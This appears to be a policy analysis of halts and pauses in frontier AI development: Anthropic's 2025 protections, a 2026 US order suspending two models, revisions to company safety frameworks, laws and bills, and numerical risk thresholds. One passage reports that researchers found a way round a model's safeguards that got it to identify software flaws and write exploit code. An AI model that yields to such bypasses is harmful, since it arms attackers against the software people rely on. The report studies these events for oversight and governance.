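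### Anthropic's protections of May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with its AI Safety Level 3 protections. Its policy at the time required these stronger protections before release if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had this ability, so it applied the protections as a precaution.

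Anthropic halted only certain conversations. Its filters checked users' requests and the model's answers for help with these weapons. More than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave the company's systems, made the model's weights harder to steal, but Anthropic did not claim that these controls would keep out the most capable states. Nobody outside the company could enforce its policy, and Anthropic later removed the policy's pledge to pause.

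The precaution required Anthropic to use extra computing, and it sometimes blocked questions from legitimate scientists. It did not delay the release, because staff had prepared the protections beforehand. It had no end date, and later models kept similar protections. The case supports preparing for a threshold before a model reaches it, at least where safeguards are the only defence required.

### The order of June 2026

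Thirteen months later, a US government order stopped access to two of Anthropic's models within hours. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was released to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 went to a few trusted defenders with fewer. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an order under export-control powers to cut off all foreign nationals. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company could not reliably check nationality, so it shut out everybody.

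Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called this an escalation in the use of export controls. Officials feared that hostile users could get round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the fear to Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit the flaw.

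Anthropic gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them succeeded. If that is right, the order did not delay attackers at all in getting the ability described in the report. The government could reply that a bypass found within three days of release was a reason to look for worse ones. But the government's letter gave no details, and most of the public account comes from Anthropic, the company it restricted. Anthropic also objected that applying the same standard to every developer would stop almost all new releases.

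Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and government researchers tested it. On 26 June officials restored access to Mythos 5 for selected American users. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these were over 100 companies and federal agencies. The controls ended on 30 June, after 18 days. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

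Customers lost access to a model that Anthropic had offered to hundreds of millions of people, and defenders lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks. Foreign defenders were still waiting for Mythos 5 when the order ended. The new filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. In return, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to test its most capable models and their safeguards.

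The government had not published a test that Anthropic could pass to get the models back. When the order ended, the commerce secretary said officials had been working to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, a much broader goal than fixing one bypass. Relations were already bad. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Without a published standard, outsiders could not tell how much of the halt was about cybersecurity.

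### Anthropic's decisions of November 2026

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei described two halts with different purposes, which some news reports merged. For example, the opening of *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) presents the six weeks as a delay to the model's public release, although they applied to training.

| | Release pause | Training delay |
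|---|---|---|
| What stopped | General release of new frontier models | The main training run (pretraining) of the next model |
| Reason | Misuse filters below the standard Anthropic wanted | Security of the weights, and alignment |
| Length | Until the filters improve, with no date | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Who decides when it ends | Anthropic | Anthropic |

The release pause closely follows the threshold argument, because Anthropic held back more capable models after judging that its safeguards were not good enough for them. The training delay follows it only in part. Better security prevents people who would misuse a model from stealing its weights, but alignment mostly concerns what a model does when nobody is misusing it. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that it could last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

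*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving over 100 more. The company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that it had joined the stock market only 11 days before, raising $81 billion. Investors evidently did not expect the delay to be ruinous, but one morning's share price proves little, especially as rumours of an encryption breakthrough at Anthropic were also circulating.

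#### How much time it gained

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the group's model slightly understates the effect. The estimate is so small because staff can still run experiments and improve existing models during the delay, then use what they learn when the training run begins.

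Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Lifland's group expects that keeping to this wait throughout the period when AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. A 60-day wait, the shortest that Amodei proposed for the whole industry, would delay it by 126 days, far less than the extra year or two that he had hoped pacing might provide.

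Other critics questioned whether Anthropic was giving up anything. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks refining those models anyway. Another answered that moving so many researchers to safety work was a real sacrifice. Outsiders would need Anthropic's original training schedule to settle this. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects to the wider strategy of leading the field to set an example. Mowshowitz thinks this encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy Anthropic's safety practices, which he considers still "woefully inadequate".

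The estimates of two or three days fairly measure how little the delay slows AI research, but they understate how much it protects against theft. Nobody can steal weights that don't exist yet, and the security staff can work throughout the delay. For that purpose, k is 1 and c is 0, so the six weeks count in full. The delay gives almost no protection against a rival that trains an equivalent model.

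### What seems to make a halt work

There are seven cases, counting the November decisions separately. They differ in who had to stop, how clearly the forbidden activity could be defined, and whether people knew what would end the halt.

| Case | Who had to stop | What was off limits | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | A small field | Two named kinds of experiment | Known hazards or adequate containment |
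| Gain-of-function | Federally funded laboratories | Unclear at the edges | A new review policy |
| Mirror bacteria | A few laboratories | One kind of organism and its key parts | Compelling evidence of safety |
| May 2025 protections | One company | Release without the protections | Protections in place |
| June 2026 order | One company | Two named models | None published |
| November release pause | One company | New frontier models | Better filters, by an unpublished standard |
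| November training delay | One company | One training run | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress |

Halts seem to work better when they have few participants, a clear target and a stated condition for restarting. The recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria halts did well on all three, and scientists kept to both without a law. The gain-of-function pause had a vaguer target, and some work was exempted. The June order stopped the models at once, but it didn't make clear to the company what would satisfy the government.

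For the AI cases, though, "few participants" is misleading. In each case only one company had to stop, even though several others could build similar models. At Asilomar, by contrast, the people who agreed to the rules included most of those who could do the experiments.

Two other episodes test the pattern. In 2015 an international summit declared it irresponsible to create gene-edited babies until the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed. The act and the conditions for allowing it were clear, but many laboratories had the tools, and in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of edited twins. This fits the view that a halt is more likely to hold when few actors could break it. An open letter from March 2023 fits less well. It asked AI companies to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, so that they could develop shared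 safety rules. The request was clear and very few companies could train such a model, but no leading developer announced a pause.

So the three features may help a halt, but they are not enough. Berg and several of the mirror-life scientists were giving up their own work, whereas most signatories of the 2023 letter were asking others to stop. Commercial value may matter just as much. Nobody was making money from recombinant DNA in 1974 or from mirror bacteria in 2024. There are only seven main cases and at least five plausible explanations, which often occur together, so no one can work out how much each explanation contributes.

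The choice of cases also makes halts look more successful than they are, because people remember the halts that happened and forget most of the proposals that were never adopted. A halt that people obey may still achieve little. The recombinant DNA moratorium may have guarded against a small danger, mirror bacteria cannot yet be made, and the November decisions were only days old in early December 2026. None of the seven halts had to restrain a capable rival determined to continue.

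## Written rules: what developers and governments say would make them stop

The leading AI developers have published policies on what they will do when a model becomes dangerous, and governments have begun to write rules too. These texts are good evidence of what developers and governments have promised, but weaker evidence of what anyone will do, because a company can usually rewrite its own policy. Nearly all of them make a model's release depend on the developer's safeguards, and hardly any include the condition central to the threshold argument, that people outside the company are ready to defend against misuse.

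### What four companies have promised

| Company and date of text | Biological threshold | Cyber threshold | What stops if safeguards fall short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Significant help for people with basic training to make known weapons; replacing scarce experts in making new ones | None | Nothing automatically |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: meaningful help for novices to make known threats. Critical: enabling experts to make highly dangerous new ones, or doing all the work without people | High: automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help | High: release. Critical: development too |
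| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Enough help for people with modest resources to add severe expected harm | Enough help with major attacks to add severe expected harm | Release |
| Meta, February 2025 | Known weapons in the hands of less skilled people; high-impact weapons, known or new, for skilled ones | Automated takeover of a well-protected company network; exploiting critical flaws before defenders can patch them; fraud on a huge scale | High: release. Critical: development too |

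The first row comes from version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The other companies often revise their policies, so some details may have changed since 2025.

Anthropic's lack of a cyber threshold is the oddest case. The company withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking ability, yet its policy sets no level of hacking ability at which it must act. The policy therefore did not require Anthropic's most consequential release decision of the year. The decision is to Anthropic's credit, but outsiders could not have predicted it from the policy and can't use the policy to predict the next one.

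For known biological weapons, Anthropic plans to keep the protections it introduced in May 2025 or use better ones. For new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19, it plans to apply protections of that strength to more kinds of request. It will also identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to them. This is a small step towards strengthening society's defences, but Anthropic can release the model even if nobody follows the advice.

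Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who runs the policy, make the final decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals already pose the same danger, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group that helps choose the board and holds no shares in the company.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is stricter as written. At the High level, safeguards must be ready before release. At the Critical level, they must be ready during development, and OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had worked out what safeguards would be sufficient. The Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee, makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who decide under the oversight of a board committee.

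The Critical level has been tested once in practice. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that Astra was the first model the company had placed at that level, for cybersecurity. OpenAI released the model that autumn with stronger safeguards. Two weeks before the announcement, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had described the preparations, which included more secure research environments and closer monitoring of the models' written reasoning. These measures all concern OpenAI's own systems.

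OpenAI was also rewriting its safety framework, including its strictest rule, in the same month that it first expected that rule to apply. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that a new version was on its way and that the extra monitoring used about 20% more computing. A day earlier, Darth Sahara (2026), in *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ*, had reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team and divided responsibility for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks among other departments. There may be good reasons for both changes. For example, a rule written in 2025 might fit a 2026 model badly.

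Google DeepMind's thresholds can take society's defences into account. A model crosses a threshold when it adds enough to expected harm, which depends on how well people are protected. Good DNA screening could in principle keep a capable model below the threshold, though the framework includes no method for calculating this effect. Once a model crosses a threshold, staff write a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable), which an internal council must approve before general release.

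Meta comes closest to the threshold argument. One of the outcomes it wants to prevent is a model that finds and exploits critical flaws in popular software before defenders can find and patch them. This amounts to comparing the defence time, D, with the head start, L. The same model could cross the line in March but not in September if software companies had fixed the flaws by then. Meta has no equivalent wording for biology, and its own leaders decide whether a model has crossed the line in either field.

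### What happens when a rival goes ahead

All four companies allow themselves to relax their commitments if a competitor is less careful. OpenAI may lower its requirements after confirming that another developer has released a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must then announce the change, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind says its adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

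Meta's exception is part of its threshold. The Critical level covers only models that would *uniquely* enable a catastrophe, and a model is no longer unique once a rival has released an equivalent. This follows from measuring uplift against the tools people already have. But it means the first company to reach a capability faces the strictest rule, and one reckless release can loosen the rule for every company that measures risk this way.

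These exceptions address the objection that one company halting alone achieves little. Their weakness is that each company decides for itself whether a rival has been reckless, when it has a strong commercial reason to think so.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023 and called it a public commitment to a concrete framework (Anthropic, 2023). The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each a set of protections for models of a certain capability. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outpaced its ability to put those protections in place. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

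The promise always had exceptions. The 2023 text allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024, a footnote also allowed it to lower its requirements if a rival was passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic would admit how dangerous the situation was and press the US government to regulate. The introduction to version 3.4 therefore slightly overstates the old commitment when it describes it as holding regardless of what other developers did.

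Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of its revisions, and the policy has its own changelog. The main changes are these:

| Version | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Full testing every six months instead of three; a general argument that a model is safe replaces fixed tests |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | No more promise to define tests for the next safety level before reaching the current one |
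| 2.2 | May 2025 | Security for ASL-3 models no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Complete rewrite; the promise to pause goes |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Anthropic makes clear that it may still pause whenever it chooses |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand outside review of risk reports |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
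| 3.4 | July 2026 | Narrower threshold for automated AI research; at least 200 employees, rather than all regular staff, see risk reports in full |

When Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December, version 3.4 was still the current one.

Some of these revisions came shortly before the release of a model they affected. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. It redefined the threshold for novel weapons two weeks before releasing Mythos 5. It then judged, with some difficulty, that Mythos 5 was below the new threshold. Anthropic may have revised its rules to suit the models, or it may have noticed problems with the rules when it first had to apply them, as people often do. Outsiders can't tell which, because Anthropic both wrote the rules and applied them.

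Anthropic also changed what it means by a catastrophe. In 2023, its examples were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In version 3.4, they are existential threats and "fundamental destabilization of global systems". A biological attack that killed 5,000 people would clearly have counted in 2023 but might not now.

#### The stated reasons

Anthropic (2026) explained the February rewrite in a post that is unusually frank about what had gone wrong. It gave three reasons.

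Anthropic found its thresholds much harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such a trial finished.

The second reason was political. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but they had become more interested in competitiveness and economic growth.

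The last reason was that a single company might be unable to build the protections needed for more capable models. Anthropic cited a RAND report, which found that stopping top-priority operations by the world's most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic argued that a developer that paused for this reason would let those with the weakest protections set the pace, and would lose its ability to do safety research.

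The first reason is a better argument for clearer thresholds, or for more caution while the evidence is unclear, than for removing the promise. The last reason is much stronger, but also the most awkward. Anthropic could have kept its promise by defining the future protections so loosely that they were easy to meet. It rejected that as contrary to the spirit of the policy, and changing the policy openly was more honest. But the promise was to pause if the company could not build the protections in time, and Anthropic removed it because it might soon have had to pause.

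#### The criticism

Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft of the new policy, told *TIME* in February that the change was understandable but a bad sign about how prepared society was. He worried that without clear thresholds, danger could build up gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

Others doubt that companies should write these rules at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responded to Amodei's September call to slow the whole industry. Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to go public. In Karpf's view, even a sincere chief executive in that position is the wrong person to set the pace.

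Rivals and governments could base plans on Anthropic's 2023 promise, but they can't do the same with its statement that it would strongly consider pausing in cases its policy doesn't cover. Anthropic's defenders can point out that the company delayed training and held back new models in November 2026, though no promise required it to.

### When Anthropic would still have to wait

What remains of the promise is two commitments to delay, in an appendix to the new policy. Both cover only "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. Models cross that threshold when they could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or when automated research has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress.

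| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly nobody else is close | To delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead has gone |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their protections, delaying if necessary |
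| A competitor has a much better protection that would cost Anthropic no more to copy | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Anthropic has not promised to delay if rivals are close behind and at least one of them can't show that its risks are contained. That fairly describes late 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI were level on general ability and nobody had strong evidence about every competitor's protections. Anthropic would also lose the most by keeping such a promise in that situation.

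The definition of "highly capable" leaves another gap because it depends entirely on a model's ability to do AI research. A model that could design a pandemic virus but was mediocre at improving AI would not trigger either promise to delay.

The appendix may nevertheless have become relevant. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold for automated AI research, based on what it expected of future models rather than what it had seen in current ones. A day earlier, in the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged that model to be still below the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner thinks both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going. It may still be hard to work out whether Anthropic now has to wait for something.

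### Public commitments and laws in force

The strongest promise the four companies have made is probably the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer now called Z.ai. Each promised to set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep the risk below them. The commitments make no exception for cases where a rival goes ahead. But each company chooses its own thresholds, and nobody can enforce the promise.

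The European Union has gone further by requiring companies that sell the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic" risks under its AI Act. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to comply. Companies that sign it agree to decide in advance which risks are acceptable, and to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if its risks meet that standard. The code covers chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it. Meta refused but must still comply with the Act.

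Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, and can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. These powers cover only sales and use in Europe, so the Commission cannot stop a training run in California.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. This threshold is far below either of Anthropic's definitions. New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish frameworks.

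SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it has published, with a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, but it doesn't let California block a model. The fine is tiny for companies of this size. And because a company can break the law by failing to keep a promise, its lawyers will want it to promise less. Anthropic deals with these legal duties in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so a California court would probably not enforce the promises in its better-known policy.

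In October 2026, heads of AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei says it advocated steps similar to those Anthropic had taken with embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with roughly the same access as an employee. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, treats the accord as a voluntary industry effort. The accord is not a law and gives the government no new power over a model.

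The US government showed in June 2026 that it can stop a model without any of these rules. Its order used export-control powers, which Congress did not write for chatbots. The main question for Congress is therefore what officials should have to show before they can block a model.

### Bills before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced models. Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require tests, and let the government block dangerous models.

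- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, in its revised form, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

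Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. Open-weight models have recently been catching up with the leading models in four to eight months, so the first dangerous capability to appear after the bill passed could be available to anyone long before the regulator was ready.

A separate bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. It would stop far more than the threshold argument requires, and would apply no matter how good defences were.

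| Rule | Is it binding? | Can a government use it to block a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes, on the European market |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but a way to comply with the Act | Only through the Act |
| SB 53 | Yes | No |
| White House accord | No | No |
| The three main US proposals | Not yet law | Yes, if Congress passes them |

### Two proposals from the companies

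On 30 November 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both proposed rules for the whole industry.

In June, Amodei called for a government power to stop or discourage companies from releasing models with a serious chance of causing a catastrophe. In November he went further, proposing that companies be required to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and that government agencies or testers licensed by them examine the model. The government could then block its release, its internal use or its training if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wants officials to follow a defined procedure so that they can't make arbitrary decisions in secret.

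He also considered two ways of slowing the whole industry. One is to cap the computing power companies may use to improve AI. The other, which he prefers, is to block a model that reaches a certain capability "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Parekh explains the preference by saying that the second option rewards companies for making models safer, whereas a cap only slows them down. He calls the result close to a licence to train, and thinks it was the essay's most far-reaching idea and the one that got the least attention.

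Lifland supports giving the government the power to block models because he thinks companies can't be trusted to weigh the public's interest against their own. But he would rather cap research computing, because he thinks bitter disputes over individual models are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so poor. He is mainly worried about superintelligence. For misuse, Amodei's version seems better, because a cap would slow medical and dangerous uses alike and would hardly affect a small biological model that needs little computing.

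Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei wants any federal law to set minimum standards that states can exceed in most areas. Amodei also thinks companies should remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even when they obeyed the rules. Mowshowitz, who criticises much else in Amodei's essay, strongly agrees on both points.

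In OpenAI's much shorter proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggest shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The condition for passing each limit is "demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place" (quoted in Downes, 2026). Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Altman added that the limits could rise as people became more confident in safety measures and more capable themselves.

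Downes considers this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since a limit could still hold a company back for years if it moves only after the company has demonstrated something. But somebody has to judge the demonstration, and as Parekh notes, OpenAI gives the government no role and provides no means of enforcement.

OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. Perplexity might be a reasonable measure of general ability, but it is a poor measure for misuse because it doesn't separate hacking or virology from everything else. Kimi K3.1 Pro did better than GPT-6 Astra on a general index but much worse at breaking into networks. Under a limit on general ability, Kimi would have counted as the more dangerous model.

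OpenAI's earlier policy papers are more relevant to the threshold argument. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a period when AI gives defenders an advantage that may not last. OpenAI wants defenders to find and fix weaknesses before the ability to attack becomes widely available, and wants governments to require developers and users of AI to secure the systems they control. The third premise of the threshold argument relies on the same reasoning, but OpenAI applies it to cybersecurity as a reason to speed up defence rather than halt the model.

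The first part of those proposals dealt with testing before release. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which critiques this part, CAISI would have to test each new model but could not block one, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The rule's strength would therefore depend on whether CAISI had enough staff to finish its tests on time. Because there are only about five leading developers to cover, the institute thinks the government might get faster and more independent assessments by doing them itself than by building up a new industry of private assessors.

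### What every text leaves out

Suppose a developer has trained a model that is very good at hacking. The model's safeguards are excellent, an open-weight equivalent will appear in five months, and the country's hospitals need eight months to protect themselves. Under the four companies' policies, with the possible exception of Meta's, the developer could release the model tomorrow. That may well be the right decision, since the safeguards are good and hospitals might benefit from the model. But the hospitals will still be unprepared for three months after the open-weight model appears, and the policies don't oblige the developer to warn them, give them early access or tell the government about the gap.

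The opposite mistake is also possible, because OpenAI's policy would hold back a model with weak safeguards even if every hospital had finished its work and those safeguards mattered much less.

Both mistakes happen because the companies wrote rules about the risk from their own products, which is a reasonable place to start because they can control that risk. The threshold argument is about the risk from everyone's products, including open-weight models that have no effective safeguards. A company policy can't do much about that wider risk, but a law could. Among the public rules, the approval required by the MONITOR Act would give officials an obvious opportunity to ask about hospitals and DNA companies, but it wouldn't require them to ask.

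A rule that answered the threshold argument would have to name the defence, the share of people or systems it must reach, and what must stop until then. For example, a government could forbid anyone to publish the weights of a model that designs human viruses until every DNA supplier in the country screens its orders. A regulator could check whether that had happened, and a developer would know what had to change before it could publish. The rule would also give AI companies, which could be powerful customers of DNA suppliers, a reason to help get the screening done.

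## How the threshold would be assessed

If a rule makes a model's release depend on DNA screening, somebody still has to judge how likely an attack is, how much harm it would do and how much screening is enough. In biology, these judgements start with expert forecasts because no AI-assisted epidemics have been recorded.

### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the largest survey of experts on how AI might help people use biological weapons. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) questioned 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity, most of them with doctorates, and 22 generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. They then revised their estimates for 13 hypothetical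 advances in AI, and for a scenario with better protections.

| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with better model safeguards and compulsory DNA screening | 0.4% |

The experts forecast that the protections would remove about nine tenths of the increase. But their 0.4% figure was for a world where the most capable models were closed and hard to trick, and where major economies required DNA companies to check every customer and order. Neither condition was met in late 2026, so the figure does not estimate the risk at that time.

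The experts greatly underestimated how fast AI would progress. Most thought the abilities in the survey would arrive between 2030 and 2040, but OpenAI's o3 had matched the virologists by April 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks AI could probably also do well by then on long written questions about creating biological threats, another ability in the survey.

A newer survey gives some reason to doubt the 1.5%. For the Active Site laboratory trial, the Forecasting Research Institute questioned 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. AI had already matched the virologists on the troubleshooting test by then, yet the median estimate was again 0.3%, even though the newer question was slightly broader and also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The panels were different, so the comparison is imperfect,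 but the newer panel evidently didn't think the test result made the danger five times greater.

The two panels agreed much more closely about laboratory work. The newer panel's median estimate was 1.3% for a hypothetical trial in which half the participants completed the core tasks, and the older panel's was 1.25% for half of non-experts making influenza. A laboratory result may therefore be a better trigger than a written test, because experts seem to interpret it more consistently.

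After learning that models had given no detectable help in the real trial, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. The median estimate fell to 0.2%. Virologists had predicted the trial's results worst. They expected 40% of novices with models to succeed, while superforecasters expected 16% and the true figure was about 5%. Because experts have underestimated how quickly models' test scores would rise but overestimated the practical help models would give, there is no simple correction to apply to their next forecast. They now expect 7% of novices with models to succeed in a 2026 repeat of the trial, and 11% in 2030.

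No comparable panel forecast appears to exist for cyberattacks. The closest is a calculation in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), which starts from an estimate that cyberattacks cost the world about $500 billion a year without AI's help. That estimate includes spending on defence and has a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 totalled only $16.6 billion. If AI made cybercrime 10% worse, the extra harm would be $50 billion a year based on the $500 billion estimate, but less than $2 billion based on the FBI figure.

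Anterola and colleagues use a formula much like the one for residual risk, with an extra factor for how widely the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for ordinary public access, lower for selected users, and possibly higher for open weights.

Small improvements at each stage of an attack can greatly raise the chance that the whole attack succeeds. If an attack has five stages and each works 80% of the time, the whole attack works 33% of the time. A model that raised each stage to 90% would raise the total to 59%. But an assessor who slightly overestimates the chance of success at every stage will greatly overestimate it for the whole attack. Anterola and colleagues present their cyber numbers as illustrations, and in biology they found too little evidence to justify a numerical threshold.

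### Limits written as numbers

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of threshold for judging a model too dangerous. A capability threshold is defined by something the model can do, such as guiding a novice through making a known virus. A risk threshold is the highest acceptable probability of a given amount of harm. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, while regulators in older industries often use numerical risk thresholds.

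In American aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable if it is above one in 10,000 a year, and broadly acceptable if it is below one in a million. Between those levels, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

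To apply such a limit to the biological forecasts, multiply the annual probability by the death toll. With the smallest toll that the 2025 survey counted, the baseline is

0.003 × 100,000 = 300 expected deaths a year.

At 1.5%, the expected number of deaths is 1,500 a year, so the advance in AI adds 1,200. Suppose, for illustration, that a government will tolerate at most 500 additional expected deaths a year.

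| If the forecast increase is | Additional expected deaths a year | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times too high | 120 | Release |
| Correct | 1,200 | Halt |
| Ten times too low | 12,000 | Halt |

A tenfold error is plausible. In the newer survey, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of an outbreak at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The death toll is just as uncertain. If the epidemic killed 10 million people, expected deaths would rise by 120,000 a year. Even if that figure were ten times too high, the true increase would be far above the limit.

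The choice of limit can matter as much as the forecast. Koessler and colleagues report that British officials consider it unacceptable for the transport of dangerous substances to carry a one-in-10,000 annual chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people. The forecasters' *baseline* epidemic is 30 times as likely and at least 100 times as deadly. The comparison is rough, since the British limit is for one activity in one country and the forecast is for the whole world. But it suggests that society already lives with a higher risk from epidemics than it would accept from transporting dangerous substances.

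A halt in AI cannot remove that baseline, so a limit for AI should apply to the risk AI adds. Koessler and colleagues would measure this added risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. Deciding what to measure it against is harder. If each company assumes that its rivals will release something equally dangerous, each can conclude that its own model adds no risk, and all may behave recklessly.

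A 12-month limit may also be too short. It fits a company's planning cycle, but someone who gets help from a model this year may need several years to finish a weapon.

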